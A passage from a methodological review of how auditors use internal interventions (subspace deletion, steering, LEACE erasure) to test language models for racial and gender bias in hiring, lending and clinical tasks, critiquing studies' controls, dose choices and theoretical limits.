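Nguyen and Tan had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave the models short invented profiles of applicants to 20 universities and applicants for 40 jobs. The university profiles listed a grade average, campus clubs and strong letters of recommendation, while the job profiles listed years of experience, a degree and referrals. Only the first name suggested whether an applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

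The bias score measures how much a model's decisions vary when the same qualifications appear under a name from each of the four groups. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if the model accepts or rejects all four applicants, 43 if it treats one differently from the other three, and 50 if it splits them two against two.

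The table gives the bias scores for the untouched models and after three interventions at a single layer: averaging the race subspace over all races, deleting it, and deleting a random subspace. The percentage in brackets is the overall acceptance rate.

| Model and task | Untouched | Race averaged | Race deleted | Random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 (55%) | 5.8 (60%) | 2.6 (63%) | 0 (0%) |
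| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 (64%) | 5.3 (67%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 (52%) | 9.6 (53%) | 9.5 (40%) | 1.1 (1%) |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 (69%) | 37.8 (57%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The zeros show why bias scores should be reported with acceptance rates, since a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score. Several prompt instructions also made Gemma reject every job applicant, while a simple request not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3.

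The best evidence that a model used race comes from Gemma's admissions decisions. Deleting the race subspace left a working model with much less bias, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same size broke the model. Averaging also reduced the bias but slightly overcorrected. The acceptance rate rose from 50% to 63% for Black applicants and fell from 62% to 58% for White applicants, who then had the lowest rate of the four groups.

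Averaging was supposed to make the races indistinguishable, but in LLaMA's hiring decisions it reversed their order. Asian applicants' acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20%, while White applicants' rose from 50% to 85%. This suggests that the averaging did not change a clean encoding of race, which fits with LLaMA's lower interchange accuracy.

As a control for averaging the race subspace, Nguyen and Tan averaged the whole layer, which barely reduced Gemma's bias in admissions (to 11.9) and increased it in hiring (to 29.3). The closest comparison would have been to average a random subspace of the same size.

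### Does a race subspace work on other prompts?

If a model has one general encoding of race, a subspace learned from one set of prompts should also work on others. Nguyen and Tan tested this in three new settings by averaging the subspace they had learned from Gemma's admissions decisions.

In a hiring model, deleting the subspace identified with race lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, which was reported as a success. But deleting a random subspace at the same layer lowered the score to 4.0 and left acceptance rates largely intact, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on having found race.

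The second was the same admissions task with the profile written as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. Averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%, so the lower bias score was meaningless. In the opposite direction, a subspace learned from lists did work on sentences.

In the third setting, the prompt stated the applicant's race and gave no name. The bias score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the entire layer lowered it about as much, to 5.1. LLaMA's subspaces did not reduce bias in any new setting.

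When names conveyed race, Gemma accepted White applicants most often, at 62%. When the prompt stated race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. An auditor who stated race in the prompt would have reported a bias against White applicants, while real applicants, who usually give a name but not a race, would have faced the opposite bias.

Karvonen and Marks chose invented scenarios partly because of these failures, to test whether the directions they learned would carry over to real résumés. The directions did carry over, and differences between the two studies might explain why. Karvonen and Marks's models had between 12 and 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had 2 and 3 billion. Karvonen and Marks also learned their directions from 116 different scenario templates, whereas Nguyen and Tan learned each subspace from prompts that all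 had the same format. Finally, a single direction can capture less detail about the prompt than a subspace with hundreds of dimensions.

### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

A much larger study tested whether the preference for women and Black applicants is specific to a few models. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, covered 29 models and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment. They generated applicants from official labour statistics, and each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications. A logistic regression then separated the weight of each qualification from the weight of each protected attribute.

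Twenty of the models had been through alignment training, which adapts a model to human instructions and preferences. All 20 favoured women, and 18 favoured Black applicants. Given two otherwise identical applicants, these models on average chose the woman over the man 53% of the time, the Black applicant over the White one 52% of the time, and the disabled applicant over the non-disabled one 48% of the time.

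Because the regression includes qualifications, an auditor could also use it to rank their effects against those of gender, race and disability. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as one extra year of education, and being Black helped about as much as eight extra months. Having a disability hurt a candidate about as much as losing six or seven months of education. But these models gave far more weight to experience than to education, so being a woman helped less than three extra months of work experience did.

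By contrast, employers in past field experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more, according to the meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues use for comparison.

Wang and colleagues also compared ten aligned models with their versions from before alignment training. The training increased women's advantage by 396%, Black applicants' advantage by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. They conclude that alignment amplifies the role of these attributes. Each effect did grow, but the models had chosen almost at random before alignment, and the training also increased the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Measured in equivalent years of education, women's advantage barely changed, from 1.2 years to 1.3, and the disability penalty shrank from 1.6 years to 0.9.

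Wang and colleagues also analysed activations, but without intervening on them. They changed one attribute in the prompt, such as non-disabled to disabled, and recorded how far the activations at each layer moved towards choosing that applicant. In Olmo-3 32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, alignment raised this measure for gender and race in the deeper layers and lowered it slightly for disability. The measure shows where in the network the preference builds up, but at the last layer it is nearly the same as the model's answer, so it adds little independent evidence there.

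Every résumé stated the attributes openly, so these results don't show how the models respond to proxies. Gemma 2B's reversal is a reason not to assume that the models would respond to proxies in the same way.

### Does race change a model's estimate of competence?

An auditor can also check for an indirect effect, where race or gender changes the model's estimate of a legitimate factor, such as competence, and that estimate changes the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* tests this with a direction for expertise. The contrast set for that direction is made up of sentences in which users say they are experienced or beginners, and it includes no résumés or protected attributes.

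The expertise direction affects hiring decisions. On the same 111 résumés, steering towards expertise raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and steering away lowered it to 25%. Llama-3 8B accepted 95% of applicants without steering, and steering away lowered its rate to 41%.

However, the applicants' race and gender made no significant difference to hiring rates. In Gemma-2 2B, the rates for Black women, Black men, White women and White men were all between 47% and 50%. The main text says that the models' internal signals still differed between these groups in the hiring task, but the appendix reports no significant differences, and the average expertise scores in Gemma-2 2B ranged only from 34.9 to 35.1. The hiring results are not evidence of a latent bias, although one did appear when users asked career questions and stated their race or gender.

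These results also aren't good evidence that the models treat applicants equally. Each of the four hiring rates for Gemma-2 2B has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the prompts contained only a role and a résumé. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with prompts like these until they added details about the company.

The results for Llama-3 8B also show that steering along a direction can change a model's decisions even when that direction doesn't explain the decisions it makes without steering. Steering towards expertise made the model hire more applicants, but without steering, the applicants it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Steering along directions for adaptability and collaboration also changed its decisions.

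### Race in clinical notes

Results from the medical studies are more mixed. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predict race in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They ran hospital discharge summaries from Black and White patients through the models and trained a classifier to pick out the features that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier had to rely mainly on other clues. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

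This feature was active on phrases such as "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and fights with the police. A removal audit could not have produced this list, because it only tests words the auditor has already thought of.

Existing descriptions of the features were of limited use. A public database described one feature as responding to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions based on clinical text.

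The researchers strengthened the race feature while the models read 500 short hospital histories and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

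These effects are huge, but they probably overstate the role of race. The feature responds to gunshot wounds and imprisonment as well as to race, so strengthening it may have made the model treat the patient as someone with a violent past. Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, which the evidence doesn't support. They also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced in a separate set of cases, which favours large effects. The experiment does show that the model's encoding of Black patients overlaps with its encoding of violence, which is worrying in itself.

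### From invented patients to real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting race features to zero. This worked when they asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition and model | Untouched | Prompt against stereotypes | Race feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
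| High blood pressure in pregnancy, Gemma-2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, Gemma-2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then tested the models on tasks closer to medical practice. The models either read a real patient's history and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case in which the patient should receive pain medication and decided whether to give it. Each text had two versions, one describing the patient as Black and the other as White.

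Race made a small but statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model. For cocaine abuse, describing the patient as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.15, which would move a probability from 50% to 54%. For fibroids in the larger model, the difference was 0.51, which would move a probability from 50% to 62%. In the pain cases, the smaller model was more likely to recommend treatment when the patient was described as Black, and the larger model was less likely to.

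Setting all the race features to zero (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger) did not change the racial gap in three of the five combinations and reduced it by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Doing this at five layers at once did not help more. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five combinations, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

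The input edits show that an auditor relying only on this internal intervention would have wrongly concluded that the models made little use of race. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in complex ones.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* supports this suggestion with three other models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It uses sentences from clinical notes that either state a patient's race or hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The models encoded the two kinds of sentence differently. The encoding was closest to words such as "African" when notes stated that patients were Black, and to words such as "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when notes only hinted at it. For White patients, the hints were closest to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", presumably because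 notes tend to record a patient's language when it isn't English.

The study then reversed the activations of selected units, making them up to five times as strong in the opposite direction. This changed some biased predictions, but substantial effects remained. The units also differed considerably between models, so an auditor couldn't assume that race units identified in one model would apply to another.

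### When encoding went with use

The same model can encode race but barely use it in one prompt, then use it much more in another. Mistral is the best example. Its race direction came from simple scenarios, so the model encoded race even there. Yet in the bare hiring prompt, its racial gap was only 2 points, and the edit changed its overall acceptance rate by 1.4 points. Adding a few paragraphs about Meta increased the gap to 12 points. Neither a test of encoding nor a test of use on the bare prompt alone would have predicted this increase.

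Gichoya and colleagues successfully trained models to predict a patient's race from X-rays. This is very strong evidence that medical images encode race, but little evidence that diagnostic models use it. A model trained to detect pneumonia might ignore race, or might rely on it if pneumonia was more common in one group in its training data. To find out, an auditor would have to erase race from the diagnostic model and count the diagnoses that change.

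The direction of the bias is also hard to predict from one setting to another. The larger models in the hiring studies mostly favoured Black applicants and women, but Gemma 2B favoured White applicants when it had only their names. The two sizes of Gemma-2 differed in which patients they recommended for pain medication.

The hiring and medical studies used different methods, so their results don't establish that internal interventions work in hiring but fail in medicine. Karvonen and Marks edited a direction learned from labelled examples at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few autoencoder features at one layer, or at most five. Medical notes might also be harder because they are more complex, although Karvonen and Marks used full résumés, which are complex too. Running Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit on Ahsan and Wallace's clinical notes would help show whether the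 domain or the method made the difference.

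## When does an intervention report an effect that the model's own decisions do not show?

Steering can reverse a model's decisions even when changing the applicants' names barely affects those decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report an example from mortgage lending in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. Gemma 3 12B had to answer "A" to approve the loan or "B" to deny it.

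Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. In 12 of these it approved only the application with the White-associated name, and in the other 10 only the one with the Black-associated name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so changing the names in the input gives good evidence that, for this prompt, they made almost no difference on average.

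Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the average activation for White-associated names from the average for Black-associated names at each layer. The resulting vector grew from a length near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then shrank to about 8 in the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal. But at both layer 24 and layer 46, the vector was only about 1% of the size of a whole representation, so most of its growth between those layers probably reflects activations getting larger in general.

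### Steering towards each group

For 100 of the pairs, they multiplied the vector by 5 to 40 and added it to the activations or subtracted it, one layer at a time.

| Applicants | Steering | Change they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with White-associated names, approved | Towards Black | Approval to denial | Almost all changed at the highest dose, in layers 18 to 24 |
| 31 with Black-associated names, approved | Towards White | Approval to denial | Apparently few changed |
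| 68 with White-associated names, denied | Towards Black | Denial to approval | Few changed |
| 69 with Black-associated names, denied | Towards White | Denial to approval | Few changed |

The second result is less certain than the others. The paper's overall conclusion implies that few of these approvals changed, but its commentary on the result seems to describe applicants the model had denied.

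Steering had little effect in Gemma's late layers, although the vectors were longest there. To test whether these vectors were just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann added the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The late-layer vectors worked better there than layer 24's own vector. Ten times the vector from layer 46 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals.

Two other models also treated the paired applications alike but responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best in later layers and mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50%, a sign that steering had damaged the model's ability to follow its instructions.

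Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four of Gemma's layers with sparse autoencoders. Some features were more active for one group's names, but none had a recognisable connection with race.

### Suppressed bias or the effect of a large push?

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma still associates race with creditworthiness but has learned to suppress the association's influence on its decisions. If so, the model would pass an audit of its outputs even though a change in circumstances could bring the bias back. They also found that new instructions or a little retraining could make Gemma favour applicants with White-associated names, which shows that it can use the information in names but not that it ordinarily does. Karvonen and Marks's hiring results make a hidden bias more plausible, since the racial gaps in two models grew sharply when the prompt became more realistic.

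One objection is that the steering created the effect. The vector is the average change in the model's activations when the name changes, so the paired applications already show the effect of a dose of 1, which is almost zero. The smallest dose in the steering experiment was 5. At a dose of 40, the added vector was about 40% as large as the representation, and ordinary applications are unlikely to produce activations like that.

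The decisions after steering support the critic. If steering had only made Gemma treat applicants with White-associated names as it treats those with Black-associated names, approvals should have fallen from 32 to about 31. Instead they fell almost to zero, with even applicants who had excellent credit being denied, and most of the applicants Gemma had already denied stayed denied.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These reversed far fewer decisions than the racial vector, so the researchers conclude that ordinary differences between names can't explain the main result. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, and the paper doesn't report rescaling them. Multiplying both kinds of vector by 40 therefore made the placebo intervention much smaller. The racial vector may have reversed more decisions because of its direction,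 or only because of its length.

The averaging probably made the placebo vectors short. If both sides of the pairs draw on the same list of names, their average difference will be close to zero whatever the model encodes. The placebo test does support the weaker conclusion that Gemma encodes something that differs systematically between the two lists of names. The cross-layer test has a similar problem, because vectors from late layers are longer, so the same multiple produces a larger intervention.

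The reversed vector is a better control because it has the same length as the original. If steering towards White left most approvals in place, length alone can't explain why steering towards Black reversed them, so the uncertainty about the second row of the table matters. Even a clear result there would show only that one direction lowers approvals, not that it does so because of race. The third and fourth rows are weak evidence either way, since a damaged model that always answered "B" would also leave every denial unchanged.

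The other results fit both readings. Tripathy and Buckmann take the opposite pattern in Qwen to mean that each model suppresses race in its own way, but models could also respond differently to large pushes. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the autoencoders found nothing because race is spread over many features, or because a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small. The autoencoders might also have found nothing because the vector doesn't represent race as such.

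### Pathways that stay silent until someone intervenes

An intervention can also change a decision by activating a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave switched off. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. In a hiring version of their example, unit 1 records gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), unit 2 is always 0, and unit 3 records years of experience. The score is

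score = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3).

Gender has no effect on this score. Suppose an auditor looking for a gender direction chooses *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines units 1 and 2 equally. A man with six years of experience has the activations (0, 0, 6), and a woman with the same experience has (1, 0, 6). Replacing his component along *v* with hers gives (0.5, 0.5, 6), which raises his score from 6 to 7. The auditor would report that gender changes the score by one point, although the model does not use gender. The swap has this effect because *v* combines unit 1, which differs between men and women, with unit 2, which affects the score, even though no single unit does both.

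Makelov and colleagues propose a test for this. The auditor removes the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and repeats the swap. In the example, the effect of gender then disappears.

One real case comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which had to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Swapping activations along one direction inside a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. With the part of that direction that the model ignores removed, the reduction was only 14%. Swapping all of the layer's activations didn't reduce the preference at all, which is another warning sign.

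In the same test, a direction in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual stream less prone to this problem. Tripathy and Buckmann steered the residual stream, so this particular mechanism is less likely to explain their results.

Makelov and colleagues found the suspect direction with distributed alignment search. The method's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that natural inputs also vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction can have a component along them and fail the test.

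Their calculation also applies to the hiring example. Swapping unit 3 to raise an applicant's experience from one year to five raises the score from 1 to 5. When the ignored part is removed from the direction, the score after the swap is only 1.8. But that holds only if the remaining direction is left shorter than 1. If the auditor rescales it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the score rises to 5 and the direction passes.

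Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments. The suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might not work on others. The disagreement over the word "illusion" matters less to an auditor, because a pathway that no application activates can't have affected anyone's decision.

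An intervention doesn't have to be large to activate a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which an auditor adds exactly the average difference between two classes. For one input, the decision changes only because the intervention activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to measure how easily interventions find them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps that distributed alignment search found on this task depended mainly on the planted pathways. The altered activations in these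 swaps tended to be closer to normal than those in genuine swaps, so measuring their distance from normal activations didn't help to identify them.

The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. When Liu and Chen added multiples of an average difference, at most 0.2% of the successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But their largest multiple was 5, the smallest that Tripathy and Buckmann tried. Checking for units outside their normal range also misses pathways in which every unit stays within its range but the combination is abnormal. It caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on planted pathways of that kind.

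### Erasing qualifications along with gender

Erasure can produce a false alarm even without a hidden pathway. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a concept may also rely on legitimate features, even when the concept's own features are enough to identify it perfectly. This happens when the legitimate features help separate the examples that are hardest to classify.

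Suppose a model's first activation encodes gender (1 for a woman, −1 for a man) and its second encodes qualifications. The model interviews everyone whose second activation is above 0, so it ignores gender. A good gender probe would use only the first activation. But if the women in the contrast set are better qualified than the men, the probe might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6). The table shows what happens to two equally qualified applicants when the auditor removes that direction.

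| | Activations before | Activations after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 0.5) | (0.12, −0.16) | Loses her interview |
| Man | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.8) | Keeps his interview |

The model was fair, but the edit made it unfair by mixing gender into the activation for qualifications. An auditor would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had relied on gender before the edit.

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on four datasets. The more closely the concept correlated with the task, the more legitimate information the method removed, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that didn't use the concept, erasure made it less accurate or made it start using the concept. A fall in accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the original model used the concept.

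LEACE avoids the problem of a badly aimed probe, but it can still remove legitimate information because it equalises the groups' averages. If men in the contrast set have more experience on average than women, LEACE removes that difference too. The resulting change in decisions would be a false alarm for an auditor who meant to hold experience fixed.

### Controls for size, dose and damage

The most direct way to test whether an effect is specific to the race direction is to compare it with random directions of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) made this comparison at 109 combinations of settings. Steering along the learned directions increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while random directions produced almost no gain. Two stricter controls also had almost no effect: vectors from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and vectors that disturbed answers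 to unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. Tripathy and Buckmann could run the label-shuffling test by randomly choosing which application in each pair to treat as Black, then rescaling the resulting vector to match the original.

One random direction is not enough as a control, because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure of social content by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest doses, although the learned direction had a much larger effect. Nguyen and Tan's random projection also had an effect, accounting for most of an apparent reduction in racial bias.

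The right control can also depend on the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task they tested, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length. An auditor of Qwen who used only random directions as controls might have missed this.

The auditor should also use realistic doses. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, the effective vectors were 77 times the size of the natural change in activations in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and edits of natural size did very little. Tripathy and Buckmann's doses are therefore not unusual for steering, but researchers who aim to control a model can use large doses without claiming that the model works that way by itself. An audit should include a dose of 1 and report every dose as a fraction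 of the activations' overall size, a unit that *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends for comparing models.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that injecting demographic vectors doesn't systematically change a model's decisions. Without a limit on how strongly the vectors are injected, a model that treats everyone equally could fail this test.

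The answer format can also cause a false alarm. In the mortgage experiment, "A" always meant approval, so a vector that merely favoured the letter "B" would look like racial bias. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors with one assignment of letters to answers and then tested them with others. On a dataset about social norms, the vectors favoured the old letter more than the intended answer under all five new assignments. On another dataset, they mostly favoured the intended answer. The risk is probably smaller for Tripathy and Buckmann, whose paired applications nearly always received the same answer, but they could easily check for it by swapping the letters.

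Agreement between steering and input edits is stronger evidence than any steering result alone. Karvonen and Marks found this agreement in hiring, where changing an applicant's college moved the decisions and a moderate internal edit mostly removed the gap. In the mortgage experiment, the two methods gave conflicting results. Someone who suspects suppressed bias could repeat the name swap with more realistic prompts, such as ones with a lender's policies or an applicant's letter. If a gap appeared and an internal edit of natural size removed it, that would be good evidence for Tripathy and Buckmann's reading.

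Finally, the auditor needs to check that the model still works. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Bashir et al., 2025) found that removing the components involved in biased outputs also affected unrelated tasks, such as recognising names in a text and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Tripathy and Buckmann detected the damage to Llama by checking the probability of the two permitted answers, but a model can still answer "A" or "B" without using the information in the application. For a mortgage model, a better test is whether people with higher credit scores are still approved more often after steering. Gemma would almost certainly have failed this test at the highest dose.

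## When do proxies go undetected?

Finding no effect of race or gender is reassuring only if the test could have found one. An audit that removes an input can miss a proxy when another input duplicates it or when few people have the value that reveals their race or gender. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. A direction learned from one kind of prompt may fail on another. Interventions on concepts can also miss a proxy because of how the model encodes the attribute or which examples the auditor uses to look for it.

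### A model that uses a proxy without representing the group

Suppose a hiring model represents each applicant by two numbers, (*q*, *z*). The number *q* measures qualifications, and *z* is 1 for applicants in postcode 1 and 0 for those in postcode 2. The score is *q* − 2*z*. As in the lending example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in postcode 1, so *z* averages 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Average qualifications are the same in both groups and in both postcodes. Group A therefore scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points lower on average, although neither number represents group membership.

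What an internal intervention finds in this model depends on the contrast set.

| Contrast set | Direction found | Score gap after the edit | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of applications that differ only in name | None | 1.2 | 0 |
| Everyone in group A and everyone in group B | (0, 1), the postcode | 0 | 1.2 |
| Members of both groups who live in the same postcode | None | 1.2 | 0 |

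An auditor who swaps names will correctly find that names don't affect the model's scores, but might wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups alike. The auditor can find the postcode direction by comparing the groups' averages. Setting *z* to 0.5 for everyone turns each score into *q* − 1 and closes the gap between the groups.

The edit doesn't show that this model uses group membership. The model only uses postcodes, but the edit would have the same result in one that first estimates the chance that an applicant belongs to group A (0.8 in postcode 1, 0.2 in postcode 2) and then deducts points in proportion. If postcode is the only clue to the group, the two models can rank every applicant identically. A second clue, such as a name, would separate them, because a name common in group A would raise the second model's estimate and change nothing in the first.

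He and colleagues give a formula that shows why population averages mix an attribute with its correlates. In the notation of this example, let *p* be the share of applicants in postcode 1, and let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the covariances between representation and group within postcodes 1 and 0 (the value of *z* for postcode 2). Let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average representations in the two postcodes, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ the shares of residents who belong to group A. Then

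overall covariance = (1 − *p*)*c*₀ + *pc*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

The first two terms describe what the representation reveals about the group among people with the same postcode, and the last describes what it reveals only because postcode and group are correlated. With groups of equal size, the first two terms are zero here and the last is 0.25 × (0, 1) × 0.6 = (0, 0.15), so the whole "group direction" comes from the postcode.

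The best remedy is to compare the groups both across the whole population and within postcodes. If only the population averages give a direction that closes the gap, the model probably relies on the postcode and encodes nothing more about the group. The auditor should then rank the postcode as a separate concept. The comparison within postcodes requires knowing which proxy to hold fixed. If the auditor doesn't know, and no name swap can explain the gap in outcomes, the auditor has reason to randomise the inputs, as Datta and colleagues did, to see which ones account for the gap.

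This blind spot probably matters most for small models with a few dozen inputs, such as credit scores. Large language models usually do encode race and gender, though they may still use a proxy separately from that encoding.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

A model may also encode the attribute in a form that the auditor's edit doesn't change. LEACE, for example, only makes the groups' average activations equal, and groups with equal averages can still get very different decisions.

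Suppose a model's last layer contains a single number, the score, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.

| | Scores | Average | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% score 4, 80% score −1 | 0 | 20% |
| Group B | 80% score 1, 20% score −4 | 0 | 80% |

The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, and the auditor reports that erasing the group had no effect. Yet the interview rates differ by 60 percentage points, and guessing an applicant's group from the sign of the score is right 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, because the theorem covers only convex measures of error and the number of wrong guesses isn't convex. Other erasers with the same aim share this weakness, including several older methods, such as SAL, that *LEACE* shows can achieve the same guarantee.

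A model can also penalize one group relative to equally qualified people in the other and still give both groups the same average score. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and qualified applicants score 10 points more than unqualified ones. Without a penalty, group A would average 2 points higher. If the model deducts 2 points from everyone in group A, the averages are equal and erasure again has nothing to remove.

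He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If qualifications and group are associated, a representation cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each level of qualification if a linear predictor can still learn about qualifications from it. Their version of LEACE, which works within each level, would find the 2-point penalty, but it requires knowing how qualified each person was, and an employer's past decisions may not show that reliably.

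### What theory proves about later layers

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies what a classifier can do with a representation after linear erasure of an attribute. In the paper, a representation is guarded against a family of predictors if none of them can use it to predict the attribute noticeably better than a predictor that ignores the representation.

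Their results limit the gap in approval rates between two groups when a yes-or-no decision depends on a weighted sum of the guarded activations. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier can guess the group with an accuracy more than ε above 50%, the approval rates can differ by at most 2ε. In the interview example, guessing the group from the sign of the score is 80% accurate, so ε is at least 0.3 and the bound allows the 60-point gap. An auditor who edits the last layer should therefore check how accurately the best linear classifier guesses the group, as well as whether the averages match.

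The protection can fail completely when the model chooses among more than two answers. For example, the activations might form four clusters, one in each quarter of a graph, with group A in the top right and bottom left and group B in the other two. No single straight line separates the groups. But a model can use several straight boundaries to sort applicants into four job categories, one per quarter, and each applicant's category then reveals their group.

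Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. They used RLACE to remove gender until linear classifiers could predict it at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the larger group. When they then built classifiers to leak gender through four to eight categories, the chosen category revealed it almost perfectly. In a separate test with pairs of professions, classifiers trained normally to predict the profession leaked much less than ones built to leak. So a model can leak gender in the way the theorem describes, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Language models choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so an auditor can't rely on the result for yes-or-no decisions to rule out such leakage.

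If the auditor edits an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers after it can combine activations in more complicated ways. To measure how much information remains for those layers to use, He and colleagues applied LEACE to the representations of celebrity photographs in four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, a linear classifier could barely detect the erased attribute (AUC 0.54 to 0.55), but a small neural network still detected it (AUC 0.86 to 0.90). These attributes are not protected, but nothing in the method is specific to them.

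The experiment also shows that one check of erasure is uninformative. The LEACE edit guarantees that a fully trained linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to compute the edit, so an auditor cannot use that result as evidence that erasure succeeded. A probe needs new data, and at least one probe should be nonlinear.

### Can an auditor erase every trace?

Perfect erasure would leave a representation that is statistically independent of the group, so that no classifier of any kind could recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much other information can survive. If *h* is the original representation, *h*′ the edited one and *A* the group, then

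*I*(*h*′; *h*) ≤ *H*(*h* | *A*).

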